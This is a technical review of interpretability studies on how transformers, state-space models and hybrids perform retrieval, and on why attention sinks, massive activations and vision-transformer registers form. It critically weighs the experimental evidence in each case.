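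Llamba is weaker evidence than Falcon-Mamba that the mechanism is general, because it was distilled from Llama. If Llama's layer 16 puts a summary of each option at a line break, distillation rewards Llamba for putting one there too, so its agreement with Llama shows only that a Mamba-2 model can represent the two steps. Falcon-Mamba's critical layers are 35 and 36 of 64, just past the middle of the network, as in Llama. This similarity is much harder to explain by inheritance, but Falcon-Mamba also fits the account least well, because its two groups of channels depend on each other less than in the other models.

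### Putting Llama's layers back one at a time

If SSMs are weak at aggregating, an aggregate head from a transformer should help an SSM more than other transformer parts do. Bick and colleagues tested this in four steps:

1. They trained a separate Mamba-2 layer to imitate each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Each one received the output of the preceding Llama layer as its input and learned to reproduce the output of the layer it was to replace.
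2. They stacked these layers into a complete model without training them together. It scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, against Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%.
3. They replaced one layer with Llama's original, ran MMLU without any further training, put the SSM layer back, and went on to the next.
4. In the layer that made a large difference, they swapped individual heads.

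Most of the original layers changed the MMLU score little or lowered it. Layer 17 raised it from 33% to 50%, closing half the gap with Llama. Head 24 alone raised the score to 44%. Heads 24 and 27 together raised it to 50%, so the layer's other 30 heads did not raise the score further.

This is a stronger test than a single successful transplant for two reasons. First, the swaps at other layers serve as controls, because they also put an ordinary attention layer into the model. If any exact lookup over the whole prompt were enough, or if the student simply benefited from less imitation error in one place, several of these swaps should have helped. Second, pruning had already identified layer 17 and head 24, so the researchers didn't have to search for a favourable insertion point and then explain it.

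The student's training also removes the main difficulty of moving components between architectures. Each SSM layer learned to take Llama's vectors as input and produce Llama's vectors as output, so an original layer fits into the stack without any translation. But this also means that the student is not independent of Llama. Everything around the inserted head imitates Llama, including the summaries the head uses from layer 16. The result shows that layer 17 contains a function that a single Mamba-2 layer imitates badly, but it can't show that an SSM that had learned language without imitating Llama could use the same head.

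It also doesn't show that SSMs can't aggregate. The finished Llamba-8B, whose layers were also trained to work together, reached 60.7% on MMLU without any attention. It evidently has some way to choose among four options, and Bick and colleagues suggest that it spreads this work across several weak heads. After they disabled 30 of its retrieval heads, it still scored 58.1% on MMLU. But on a task that requires extracting information from web pages, Llamba scored 20.0% and Llama 90.8%. Several weak heads may be enough to choose among four options but not to extract information from a long page.

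Restoring the gather layer, layer 16, brought no comparable improvement. SSMs may already gather well enough, which is plausible because gathering is local. Alternatively, the student's aggregate step may be too poor to benefit much from better summaries. Restoring layers 16 and 17 together would distinguish these possibilities, and might also explain part of the remaining 17-point gap between the student and Llama.

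### Where hybrids retrieve

Hybrid models contain both attention and state-space layers, so retrieval can develop in either during training. If attention is better suited to aggregating, the aggregate heads should form in the attention layers. Bick and colleagues tested this in Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. They chose nine attention heads that were important for MMLU and set the last row of each head's attention matrix to zero. This stopped the final token from collecting information through these heads but left them working at every other position. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. The untouched Mamba-2 layers could have done the aggregating but evidently did little of it. Some drop was certain because the heads were chosen for their effect on MMLU, and a comparison with nine other heads would have shown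 how unusual its size was.

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) made the stronger claim that only attention performs retrieval in such hybrid models. They hid a sentence in essays of up to 4,096 tokens and asked the models about it. With all attention heads switched off, RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6 all scored 0%. Repeating the text and question in the prompt can help purely recurrent models, but it did not help these. Jamba's retrieval stayed nearly perfect when they kept only the 5 of 32 heads per layer with the most concentrated attention.

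However, removing all attention is a blunt intervention. Jamba's MMLU score fell by about 42 points without attention, compared with 6 points when it kept 5 heads per layer. This drop is partly expected because MMLU itself needs retrieval, but Michalak and Abreu also warn that every change disturbs the inputs of all later layers. A recurrent layer may fail to retrieve because it receives vectors unlike any it received in training. They also ran a more selective test in RecurrentGemma-2B, removing only the attention to the hidden sentence while the model wrote its answer. The score fell from 50.3% to 3.7%. When they instead kept only the attention to the hidden sentence, the score rose from 50.3% to 85.7%.

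In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B two contexts that contained different dictionaries and asked for answers in different languages. They then combined the stored keys and values from the first context with the recurrent state from the second. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the dictionary value from the first context in the language requested by the second. The test removed nothing and both memories came from normal text, so damage is unlikely to explain the result.

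These results show where the looked-up item comes from, but an aggregate head also needs a query that specifies what to look for. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that recurrent layers supply this query in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. They used a dictionary of eight pairs and focused on what they call the Address block, the recurrent layers just before the attention layer that does the lookup. In Qwen3.5-9B, they ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the block's output at the final token from the first run into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Moving only the attention heads of such a model into an SSM could therefore fail even if the account of the heads is correct, because the SSM might not supply the query.

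Zeng and colleagues also swapped Address blocks between the two families, which differ in the type of recurrence and whose developers trained them independently. The models represent things in different vectors, so the researchers fitted linear maps between them but left the weights of both models unchanged. They compared the transplanted block with three controls:

| Block moved | No block | Linear map only | Donor block without its recurrent mixing | Complete donor block |
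|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite-1B | 1% | 24% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite-1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite-7B | 0% | 14% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite-7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 21% | 46% |

The controls rule out the possibility that the fitted maps or the donor's MLPs solve the task by themselves. In the last row, the intact host would have scored 75%, because the researchers cut the model off after its first lookup to stop later layers from compensating. Granite-7B spreads the job over two blocks with an attention layer between them, which may be why its transplant mostly failed. The task is tiny and artificial, but unlike the Llama swap, this transfer test uses a host that never learned to imitate the donor.

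Some recurrent layers can even do the lookup. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) gave hybrids short stories, such as one where the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and asked where the ball was. They rewrote the memory of the recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer so that it placed Alice in the kitchen. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 1.3 to 2.7. It usually didn't change the model's first choice, because attention had already made "garden" much more likely. RecurrentGemma-9B was one of the three hybrids without the effect, which agrees with Michalak and Abreu's result. But their conclusion that retrieval depends exclusively on attention doesn't hold for hybrids in general.

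### Keeping only the heads that retrieve

Bick and colleagues turned their account into a way of building hybrids, which they call retrieval-aware distillation and published in February 2026. If a few heads do the retrieving, a student that keeps those heads and replaces everything else in attention with recurrence should perform almost as well as its teacher. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads, the method works as follows:

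1. Switch off each head in turn and measure accuracy on the dictionary task. The lower the accuracy, the higher the head ranks.
2. Copy the top-ranked heads into the student and put SSM heads in place of all the others.
3. Train the SSM heads to reproduce the outputs of the teacher's blocks, then train the whole student to match the teacher's predictions. This takes 12 billion tokens in total.

The measure of success is coverage, the student's average accuracy on a group of tasks divided by the teacher's. Coverage on five retrieval-heavy tasks was 95.0% when the student kept ten attention heads (2% of the total) and 49.2% when it kept none. On knowledge tasks, the ten-head student was slightly more accurate than the teacher.

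One of the five retrieval-heavy tasks is the dictionary task that ranked the heads. The ten heads should help there almost by construction, and the improvement on this task was very large. The ten-head student scored 99.0%, while the coverage figures imply about 13% for the student without attention. Nearly 60% of the improvement in average accuracy comes from this one task. On the other four tasks, coverage can be recomputed from the published scores:

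| Task | Teacher | Student with ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 60.1% | 54.2% |
| MMLU | 46.0% | 42.1% |
| School mathematics | 33.1% | 34.4% |
| Extracting facts from web pages | 78.6% | 71.1% |

On these four tasks, the ten-head student's coverage is 201.8/217.8, or 92.7%, compared with 65.5% for the student without attention. The improvement shrinks from 46 points to 27 but is still large, and these tasks played no part in choosing the heads. Coverage also overstates both students' ability because it includes points earned by guessing. Random guessing on MMLU would cover 54% of the teacher's score.

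The researchers compared their student with hybrids that keep whole attention layers at regular intervals, up to half of all layers. Of the 11 layouts with 64 to 128 heads, seven had lower coverage than the student with ten. The same seven fall short when one leaves out the dictionary task. Comparing a few of the layouts with the published ranking shows how far the choice of heads explains this:

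| Attention kept | Heads | How many of the top ten | Coverage | Coverage without the dictionary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 49.2% | 65.5% |
| Top-ranked heads | 10 | 10 | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| Layers 1 and 13 | 64 | 0 | 81.0% | 75.8% |
| Layers 1, 6 and 11 | 96 | 0 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Layers 4, 9 and 14 | 96 | 2 | 95.5% | 93.6% |
| Layers 1, 5, 9 and 13 | 128 | 2 | 89.3% | 87.3% |
| Layers 2, 6, 10 and 14 | 128 | 2 | 98.3% | 97.7% |

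The two layouts without any of the top ten heads did worst, as the account predicts. But the best layout in the table has only two of the ten and lacks the two that ranked highest. Small differences mean little, since keeping layers 1, 5, 9 and 13 under a different training schedule gave 92.6% instead of 89.3%. The gap between 89.3% and 98.3% is harder to dismiss, and the number of top-ranked heads can't explain it.

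The dictionary scores of these hybrids cast more doubt on the idea that the top-ranked heads are special. The student that kept layers 1, 6 and 11 had none of the ten top-ranked heads, yet it scored 97.6% on the task used to rank them. Other heads must have learned the role during distillation. The choice of heads seems to matter more for harder retrieval. On web pages, this student scored 50.9%, compared with 71.1% for the student that kept all ten.

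Neither the comparisons nor the appendix includes a baseline with ten randomly chosen heads, so the experiment shows that ten attention heads are enough, but not that they have to be these ten. Random heads might also learn to retrieve once training gives them nothing else to rely on. The ranking is another reason to want this control. Switching off the tenth-ranked head left the teacher with an accuracy of 15.0%, and switching off the fortieth left it with 18.1%, so much of the order beyond the first few heads may be due to chance.

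Another selection method suggests that layers can be chosen well without the retrieval account. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li et al., 2026) started from a student with only linear attention, restored one softmax layer at a time, trained briefly, and measured how much closer the student's predictions came to the teacher's. This closely resembles the Llama layer swap with some retraining added, but it assumes nothing about what a layer does. Selecting layers by this score on ordinary text worked better than spacing them evenly, and better than methods that rely on special diagnostic datasets. Because the method selects layers, not heads, the result doesn't settle whether a dictionary task picks the right heads.

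After training, Bick and colleagues checked whether retrieval had stayed in the kept attention heads. They again switched off one head at a time, in a student with 20 attention heads. Accuracy on the dictionary task fell below 70% for 11 of the 20 attention heads but for only 5 of the 492 SSM heads, so retrieval was concentrated in attention but not confined to it. Switching off the most important SSM head, in layer 9, cut accuracy to 1.6%, a larger drop than for 17 of the 20 attention heads. Roles had also shifted among the kept heads. The teacher's second most important head was in layer 4, but neither of the two heads the student kept from that layer was critical.

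They also reasoned that an SSM needs a large state mainly to remember exact items, so a student with retrieval heads should work with a smaller one. With 20 kept heads, reducing the state size from 64 to 8 did not change performance on knowledge tasks but lowered retrieval coverage from 95.8% to 90.0%. At a state size of 4, retrieval coverage was 81.0%, and accuracy on the dictionary task had fallen from 99.3% to 72.6%. The attention heads did most of the retrieval but still depended on the recurrent layers for part of it.

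## Meeting a supposed need by other means: massive activations, attention sinks and registers

The attention heads in retrieval-aware distillation reduced the student's need for a large recurrent state. Researchers can use the same idea to test an explanation of why training produces a structure. If the structure forms because the network needs something, then a network that gets it from elsewhere should perform just as well without forming the structure.

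The structure's disappearance alone doesn't show that there was a need. If the structure were a useless by-product, any change that prevented it would also leave performance intact. Researchers therefore have to remove the structure from a trained network without replacing it and check that performance drops. They also have to test a similar addition that doesn't meet the supposed need, in case the structure vanished for an unrelated reason.

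### Massive activations as hidden biases

Massive activations are a good first case because they are conspicuous. In LLaMA2-7B, a layer's output for a short sentence contains about 40,000 numbers with a typical size of 0.2, but up to four of them are far larger, with the largest over 2,000. According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, they always appear in the same two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They arise abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

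The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 long sequences, the largest one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear reduced average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37% and made perplexity infinite. Setting them to their average values instead changed nothing, and zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The model evidently depends on these numbers although they carry almost no information about the input. The same is true of a bias term, such as the $b$ in $y=Wx+b$.

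The researchers traced the supposed bias to attention. Tokens with massive activations are attention sinks, which means that they attract much of the attention from later tokens whatever they mean. Because their value vectors are also nearly the same in every text, a head that attends to them adds nearly the same vector at every position. If models develop massive activations to create this constant, an explicit constant should make them unnecessary. The researchers therefore gave each head a trainable key $k'$ and value $v'$ of its own:

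$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v')=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\;k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

In effect, each head gets one extra position to attend to. This position corresponds to no token, and its contents are the same for every text.

The paper compares three small GPT-2 models, each trained on about 2 billion tokens. One was ordinary, one had a learnable sink token at the start of every text, and one had the explicit biases. All three reached the same validation score of 3.04 (the paper calls this perplexity, but the number only makes sense as a loss). Massive activations formed in the ordinary model and in the one with the sink token. They did not form in the model with explicit biases, where most of the attention went to the added keys, even in the earliest layers.

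If the network needed only a fixed place to direct attention, unrelated to the text, massive activations should also have disappeared in the model with the sink token, but they remained. A sink token has only a single learned vector, which enters at the bottom of the network, so every head in every later layer has to compute a key and a value from whatever the residual stream holds at that position. The explicit biases give each head its key and value directly. This suggests that massive activations are a way to get constant keys and values from a token.

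Normalization explains how they could do that. Before each attention block, most current language models rescale the vector $h$ at each position according to its length:

$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

If $h$ has 4,096 channels, each with a value of 0.2, rescaling changes every value to 1. If one channel is instead 2,000, rescaling changes it to 64 and the others to about 0.006, so nearly everything that distinguished this token from others is gone. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) checked this in Llama 2 7B in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They found that tokens with massive activations had varied vectors before rescaling and nearly identical ones afterwards.

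### A place for attention, not a constant in the output

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* and separated the key from the value. They trained small Llama-style models on 5 billion tokens and counted the heads in which the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average.

| Addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Massive activations | Loss |
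|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | Yes | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 0.0% | Yes, at the sink token | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value in each head | 0.0% | No | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 0.0% | No | 3.72 |
| Learned value added to each head's output | 17.5% | Yes | 3.73 |

In the three models that gained a sink token or a key, between 72% and 75% of heads had a sink at the new position, so the attention sinks had moved and become more common. The massive activations disappeared, but only where heads received a key directly.

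These results count against part of the hidden-bias account. If heads needed a constant vector in their output, adding one should have helped, but it changed almost nothing. A key whose value was zero worked perfectly, even though it added nothing to the output. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* had already reported, in an appendix, that massive activations remained in GPT-2 after adding either a constant to the output or an extra position with both key and value fixed at zero. A key of zeros gives the same score for every query, so a head can give it more weight only by lowering all its other scores. Heads seem to need a key they can learn to match, attached to a value that adds little to the output.

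Gu and colleagues also fixed the added value at a vector with a single non-zero entry and trained a new model for each size of that entry. At a size of 1, 70% of heads used the added key as a sink. This fell to 44% at a size of 5 and 1.5% at a size of 20, where 26% of heads used the first token instead and massive activations returned. This graded response is hard to attribute to accidents of a single training run, and it fits the idea that an attention sink is useful because it keeps a head's output small.

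### Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra class token collects information about the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that in many of these models a few patch tokens end up with vectors about ten times as long as the rest. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, these outliers made up 2.4% of patches. They occurred mostly in background areas where a patch looks like its neighbours.

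The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what the outliers contain. A classifier could identify a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were more useful for classifying the image as a whole. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% from a single outlier and 17.1% from a single ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse them to store and process global information.

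They then supplied the storage directly by adding a few trainable tokens, called registers, that the model discards at the end. They trained three models this way, one on labels, one on captions and one without supervision, and the outliers vanished from the image patches in all three. Performance held or improved slightly. For DINOv2, the model trained without supervision, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. The largest effect was on a method that locates objects using a model's internal features. Its score on one dataset rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP, the model trained on captions, although the outliers had vanished there too.

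The outliers would have left the patches if the storage account were right, but also if the models had needed only a place for constants. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports a test that distinguishes the two. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, all the massive activations were in one of the four registers, which also drew most of the class token's attention. The researchers replaced the contents of every register, in every layer, with averages over 10,000 images. The registers could then no longer carry information about the individual image, yet ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0%. In three smaller models, it changed by at most 0.2 points.

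For classification, the registers work as constants. The model may not use the global information that a classifier can read from them, since the class token also holds it. The replacement test covered only classification, so registers could still store information for other tasks, such as dividing an image into regions.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in a mid-sized OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6. These neurons were consistently very active at the patches that became outliers. The researchers took each neuron's highest activation, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier then appeared at the chosen patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

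This let them add a register to a trained model without further training, by appending a token of zeros and moving the outliers onto it. DINOv2's object-location score rose from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a model trained with registers. When they instead silenced the neurons without moving the outliers, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%. This is the removal without replacement that the design calls for, and it shows that the trained model depends on the outliers.

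An untrained token of zeros can stand in for trained registers, which counts against the part of the original account that says registers work because training taught the model to use them as memory. The model already has a mechanism that produces outliers and only lacks a harmless place for them. Jiang and colleagues still think the new token holds global information, because a linear classifier reaches 84.5% on ImageNet from it, compared with 73.3% from a central patch. As with trained registers, this shows that the information can be read from the token, but not that the model uses it.

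They also confirmed that an outlier patch loses its own content. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can misclassify an object if someone writes the name of another object on it. Moving the outliers onto the patches with the writing cut the success rate of this attack from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as covering the writing in the image did.

Later work makes the original explanation look less general. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found outliers in small models as well as large ones, so size alone doesn't cause them. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, they also found patches with vectors of ordinary length that attracted very strong attention. Registers may also help in ways unrelated to outliers. *ViT-5* (2026) presents an updated vision transformer design that includes four registers by default, and attributes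 part of the design's better spatial understanding to them. An improvement after adding registers is therefore weak evidence about which need they met.

### Rival accounts of attention sinks

Researchers have proposed many explanations for attention sinks in language models. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review more than 200 studies and sort the explanations and remedies into several families. Many of the explanations start from the softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head.

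One account of attention sinks is that they act as a hidden bias, adding a constant to the head's output. Another is that they switch heads off. If a head gives 95% of its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output shrinks to about a twentieth of its usual size. Gu and colleagues found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has unusually small value vectors, and their experiments with added keys fit this second account better than the hidden bias.

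Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a third account, which they call "catch, tag, and release". Suppose a model reads 5, 9, a separator, 2, 4, and must average the numbers after the separator. In the first attention layer, 2 and 4 attend almost entirely to the separator (catch), which adds the same mark to both (tag). They carry the mark along in the residual stream (release). In the second layer, the last position spreads its attention evenly over the marked numbers and gets 3. The researchers prove that a two-layer transformer with suitable weights computes the average this way.

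On this account, the sink has to pass something on, so its value can't be close to zero. The evidence from full-sized models is less direct. In Phi-3 Medium, tokens that had attended to the same sink formed clusters, which were still visible in a much later layer. The researchers also tried three ways of halving the number of weights in this model. The method that preserved the parts of the weight matrices on which sinks depend kept more of the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but those parts probably do other things too. Zhang and colleagues regard the accounts as compatible. They suggest that sinks at the first token may well act as biases or switches, while sinks at later tokens mark segments of the text.

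If the switching account is right, a head with a proper off switch won't need a sink. Sun and colleagues tested this with gated attention, a remedy Qiu and colleagues had proposed in 2025. A gate multiplies a head's output by a factor that can be close to zero. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the gate. They counted a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30% of the attention on average.

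| What the gate depends on | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| The token's current vector, separately for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| The token's current vector, one gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| The token's original embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| The token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Nothing (a learned constant for each head) | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

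The other gates serve as controls for the gate in the second row. They are similar but lack what a head would need to switch itself off at the right moment, and most of the sinks remain when they are used. This is good evidence that sinks serve as a switch that works separately for each head and depends on the context. The massive activations are harder to interpret because they fell by about half even with gates that left most sinks in place, so part of their decline must have another cause.

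One can also remove the need for a switch. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. Sinks fell from 18.2% of heads to 0.4%, and the loss improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, sinks returned in 30.2% of heads, so sinks depend on this constraint and not on the shape of the function. In models with a billion parameters, sinks fell from 45.1% to 2.5% and massive activations did not form, though the loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07).

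### What a disappearance is evidence for

Learned keys, gates and sigmoid attention all stop sinks from forming on the first token, with little or no loss in performance. Each remedy's success seemed to confirm the explanation offered for it, but an experiment favours one explanation over another only if they predict different results.

Massive activations disappeared when each head had its own learned key and value, but not when a constant was added to the head's output. The second result is stronger evidence about their cause, as some illustrative probabilities show. If the hidden-bias and switching accounts each start at 0.5, and both give the first result a probability of 0.9, observing it leaves them at 0.5. Suppose also that the constant should remove massive activations with probability 0.8 if heads need a bias, but only 0.1 if they need a switch. Since it didn't remove them, the probability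 of the hidden-bias account falls to 0.2/(0.2+0.9), or about 0.18.

This calculation treats the accounts as mutually exclusive, which they may not be. A head that can vary how much of a constant it adds at each token has both a bias and a switch. The segment-marking account could also be true of some sinks and the switching account of others, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

The gating experiment can't rule out segment marking, even though it removed most sinks without raising perplexity. A gate can reduce a head's output but can't mark every token after a separator. If some sinks mark segments, a gated model must either mark them another way or get worse at tasks that depend on the marking. Perplexity averages over all kinds of text and could hide such a loss. Testing gated and ordinary models on learning from examples in the prompt would be more informative, because segment marking should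 matter most there.

A structure can also disappear because a change prevents the network from building it, even though the need remains. When Sun and colleagues reduced the size of each head from 128 dimensions to 8, sinks fell from 46.0% to 4.1% of heads, but perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3. Small heads may have too little room to keep a sink's key apart from all the other keys, so the drop in sinks is not evidence that they met the need another way. The higher perplexity suggests that the need went unmet, although small heads lose other abilities too. If a network does meet the need another way, perplexity may not rise, even though the need remains.

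### Removing massive activations but keeping sinks

That is apparently what happened when Sun and colleagues changed the normalization. They first worked out how massive activations form in standard models. One or two early blocks, usually MLPs, write huge values into a few channels. Later blocks add much smaller outputs, so the huge values persist until a block near the end cancels them with values of the opposite sign. Massive activations form most reliably at the first token because it can attend only to itself and so goes through the same computation in every text. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first.

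Standard models normalize only the input of each block, so nothing limits what a block can write. The researchers trained models with three alternatives, again with 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (input of each block) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Input and output of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
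| The same, but on the input side only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Normalizing a block's output limits how large a value the block can add. DynamicTanh instead squashes each channel separately, so one huge value no longer shrinks the others and can't turn a token's vector into a constant.

Sun and colleagues describe the massive activations as eliminated, which is a little strong for a maximum of 520. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median, so some of the remaining values might still qualify. Sun and colleagues also report only one result per setting, and the maximum is sensitive to ordinary training choices, ranging from 1,447 to 12,275 when they varied the learning rate, weight decay and similar settings. Even so, the maximums for all three alternatives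 are far below that range, while the share of heads with sinks stayed about the same or rose.

Attention sinks therefore don't require massive activations. Zeroing these activations damages LLaMA2-7B because the finished model relies on them, but the new training runs show that a model can learn to do without them. The models trained with DynamicTanh still used the first token as a fixed point for attention, though they produced its key in some other way.

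The claim that the two structures serve one function therefore has to be weakened. In standard models, massive activations help create sinks, so both contribute to the same result. But sinks meet a need that persists when the normalization changes, whereas massive activations are only one way of meeting it and are useful only with a certain kind of normalization. This also explains the original GPT-2 result. Explicit keys made massive activations unnecessary because heads no longer had to build a constant key from a token. The heads still needed a sink, so the attention went to the new keys.

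Sun and colleagues also found the reverse, with sinks declining and massive activations growing. They trained a model on texts of up to 4,096 tokens but left the first thousand or so positions out of the loss, so the model was never trained to predict from a short context. Only 13.0% of heads had a sink, while the largest activation rose to 38,470, ten times the usual value. Perplexity stayed at 10.1. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text, and that models trained only on long contexts have less use for this.

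The growth of the massive activations is clear, but the decline of the sinks may be partly an artefact of the measurement. The researchers measured sinks in all models on 64-token texts, and this model was never trained to predict tokens at such early positions. Its heads might behave differently there than at the lengths it was trained for. Measuring sinks in texts of several thousand tokens would show whether the model really works without them.

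## Finding out which mechanism the new architecture actually uses

The models trained with DynamicTanh had attention sinks without the massive activations that normally help create them. Networks can often produce the same result through different mechanisms, so a transfer test that measures only behaviour may not show which one a model uses. If a model without attention correctly completes [A][B]...[A] with [B], it may be performing the induction role, or it may be producing [B] in another way.

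Arora and colleagues therefore intervened in the small models they had trained on associative recall to find out how each architecture solved the task. Their first round of interventions suggested that Mamba doesn't use induction, but a second round on the same kind of models suggested that it does.

### Corrupting a key and restoring it

Suppose the context contains the pairs K 4, R 7 and M 2, followed by a divider and the query R. The right answer is 7. The measurement works as follows:

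1. Replace the R in the context with another key. Nothing now connects R with 7, so the probability of 7 collapses.
2. Run the model on this corrupted text but, between its two layers, put back the original activation at one position.
3. Check whether the probability of 7 recovers. If it does, the information about the key was at that position when it passed from the first layer to the second.

Recovery at the value, 7, means the first layer has attached R to 7 and the second layer does the lookup. This is how transformers perform induction. Recovery at the query means the first layer has already moved the answer to the end of the text. Recovery at the key means the first layer has done nothing with the pair, so the second layer must do everything. Arora and colleagues call the last two cases direct retrieval.

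For models with a width of 256, the probability of the right answer was:

| Architecture | Original text | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
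| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

These results are unusually clean because each model recovers completely at one position and hardly at all at the other two. Mamba answers almost as well as Based, but the two carry the information in different places. At a width of 32, however, Mamba recovers at the key instead of the query, so that model relies on its second layer.

Mamba needed only one layer to solve the task. The one-layer version reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version, while one-layer attention failed. On their own, these results suggest that Mamba solves the task without induction, and so the role is not necessary for recall.

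### Two steps inside one layer

An activation recorded between layers can't reveal separate steps within a layer. A Mamba layer moves information between positions twice. Its short convolution mixes each token with up to three tokens before it, and the SSM then carries the result forward. Based performs two similar steps in separate layers, with a short convolution in one and linear attention in the next. The measurement therefore falls between the two steps in Based but not in Mamba, so the two models could follow the same algorithm and still produce opposite rows in the table.

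The mixing matrix of an SSM suggests why Mamba would need the convolution. $C_t$ acts as a query and $B_s$ as a key in the weight that position $t$ gives to an earlier position $s$. For the query R to retrieve 7, $B_s$ at the position of 7 has to depend on the R before it. In the first layer of a Mamba without convolutions, $B_s$ depends only on the token at $s$. A one-layer transformer faces much the same obstacle, and the convolution can remove it for Mamba as smeared keys do for the transformer. This isn't a proof, because the $A$ matrices also depend on the input, but it predicts that a two-token window should be enough.

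Arora and colleagues trained Mamba models with convolution windows of four, three, two and one tokens, and with no convolution. Performance was close to zero with a window of one or no convolution, and jumped when the window reached two. Based also failed without a window of at least two, and it failed when the researchers replaced its short convolution with a long one. A general loss of capacity probably doesn't explain these results, because performance changed exactly when the convolution could first reach the previous token. But a short convolution may not be enough, since Hyena has one and still does badly.

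The researchers then repeated the restoration inside the Mamba layers, restoring a convolution's output at one position at a time. They had trained models at several widths and learning rates, and ten performed well enough for the test. In one, with a width of 32, the second layer's convolution moved the key to the position of the value. In the other nine, the first layer's convolution moved the key to the position of the next key, one position after the value. In the example, information about R would reach the SSM at M.

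Arora and colleagues count this as induction because one component makes the association and another retrieves it. Whether Mamba passes depends on how the role is defined. Nine of the ten models fail if the association must form at the value, but all ten pass if one part only has to attach the key and another use it for the lookup. The second definition is better for comparing architectures, since the exact position makes no difference to what the mechanism achieves. But the researchers first used recovery at the value as the criterion for induction, and broadened it after seeing where Mamba stores the information. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the result weaker evidence than a prediction stated in advance would have been.

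The results with different convolution windows also suggest that Mamba doesn't need the later position. A convolution needs a window of three to bring R to M, because R is two tokens back. Models with a window of two learned the task anyway, and restoring the activation at the value between layers didn't help them. They presumably join R and 7 at the position of 7, inside a layer. If so, the default window allows Mamba's usual preference for the next key, but recall doesn't require it.

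The researchers ran these finer interventions only in Mamba. DeltaNet and Hyena may also perform two steps inside the layer that seems to retrieve directly.

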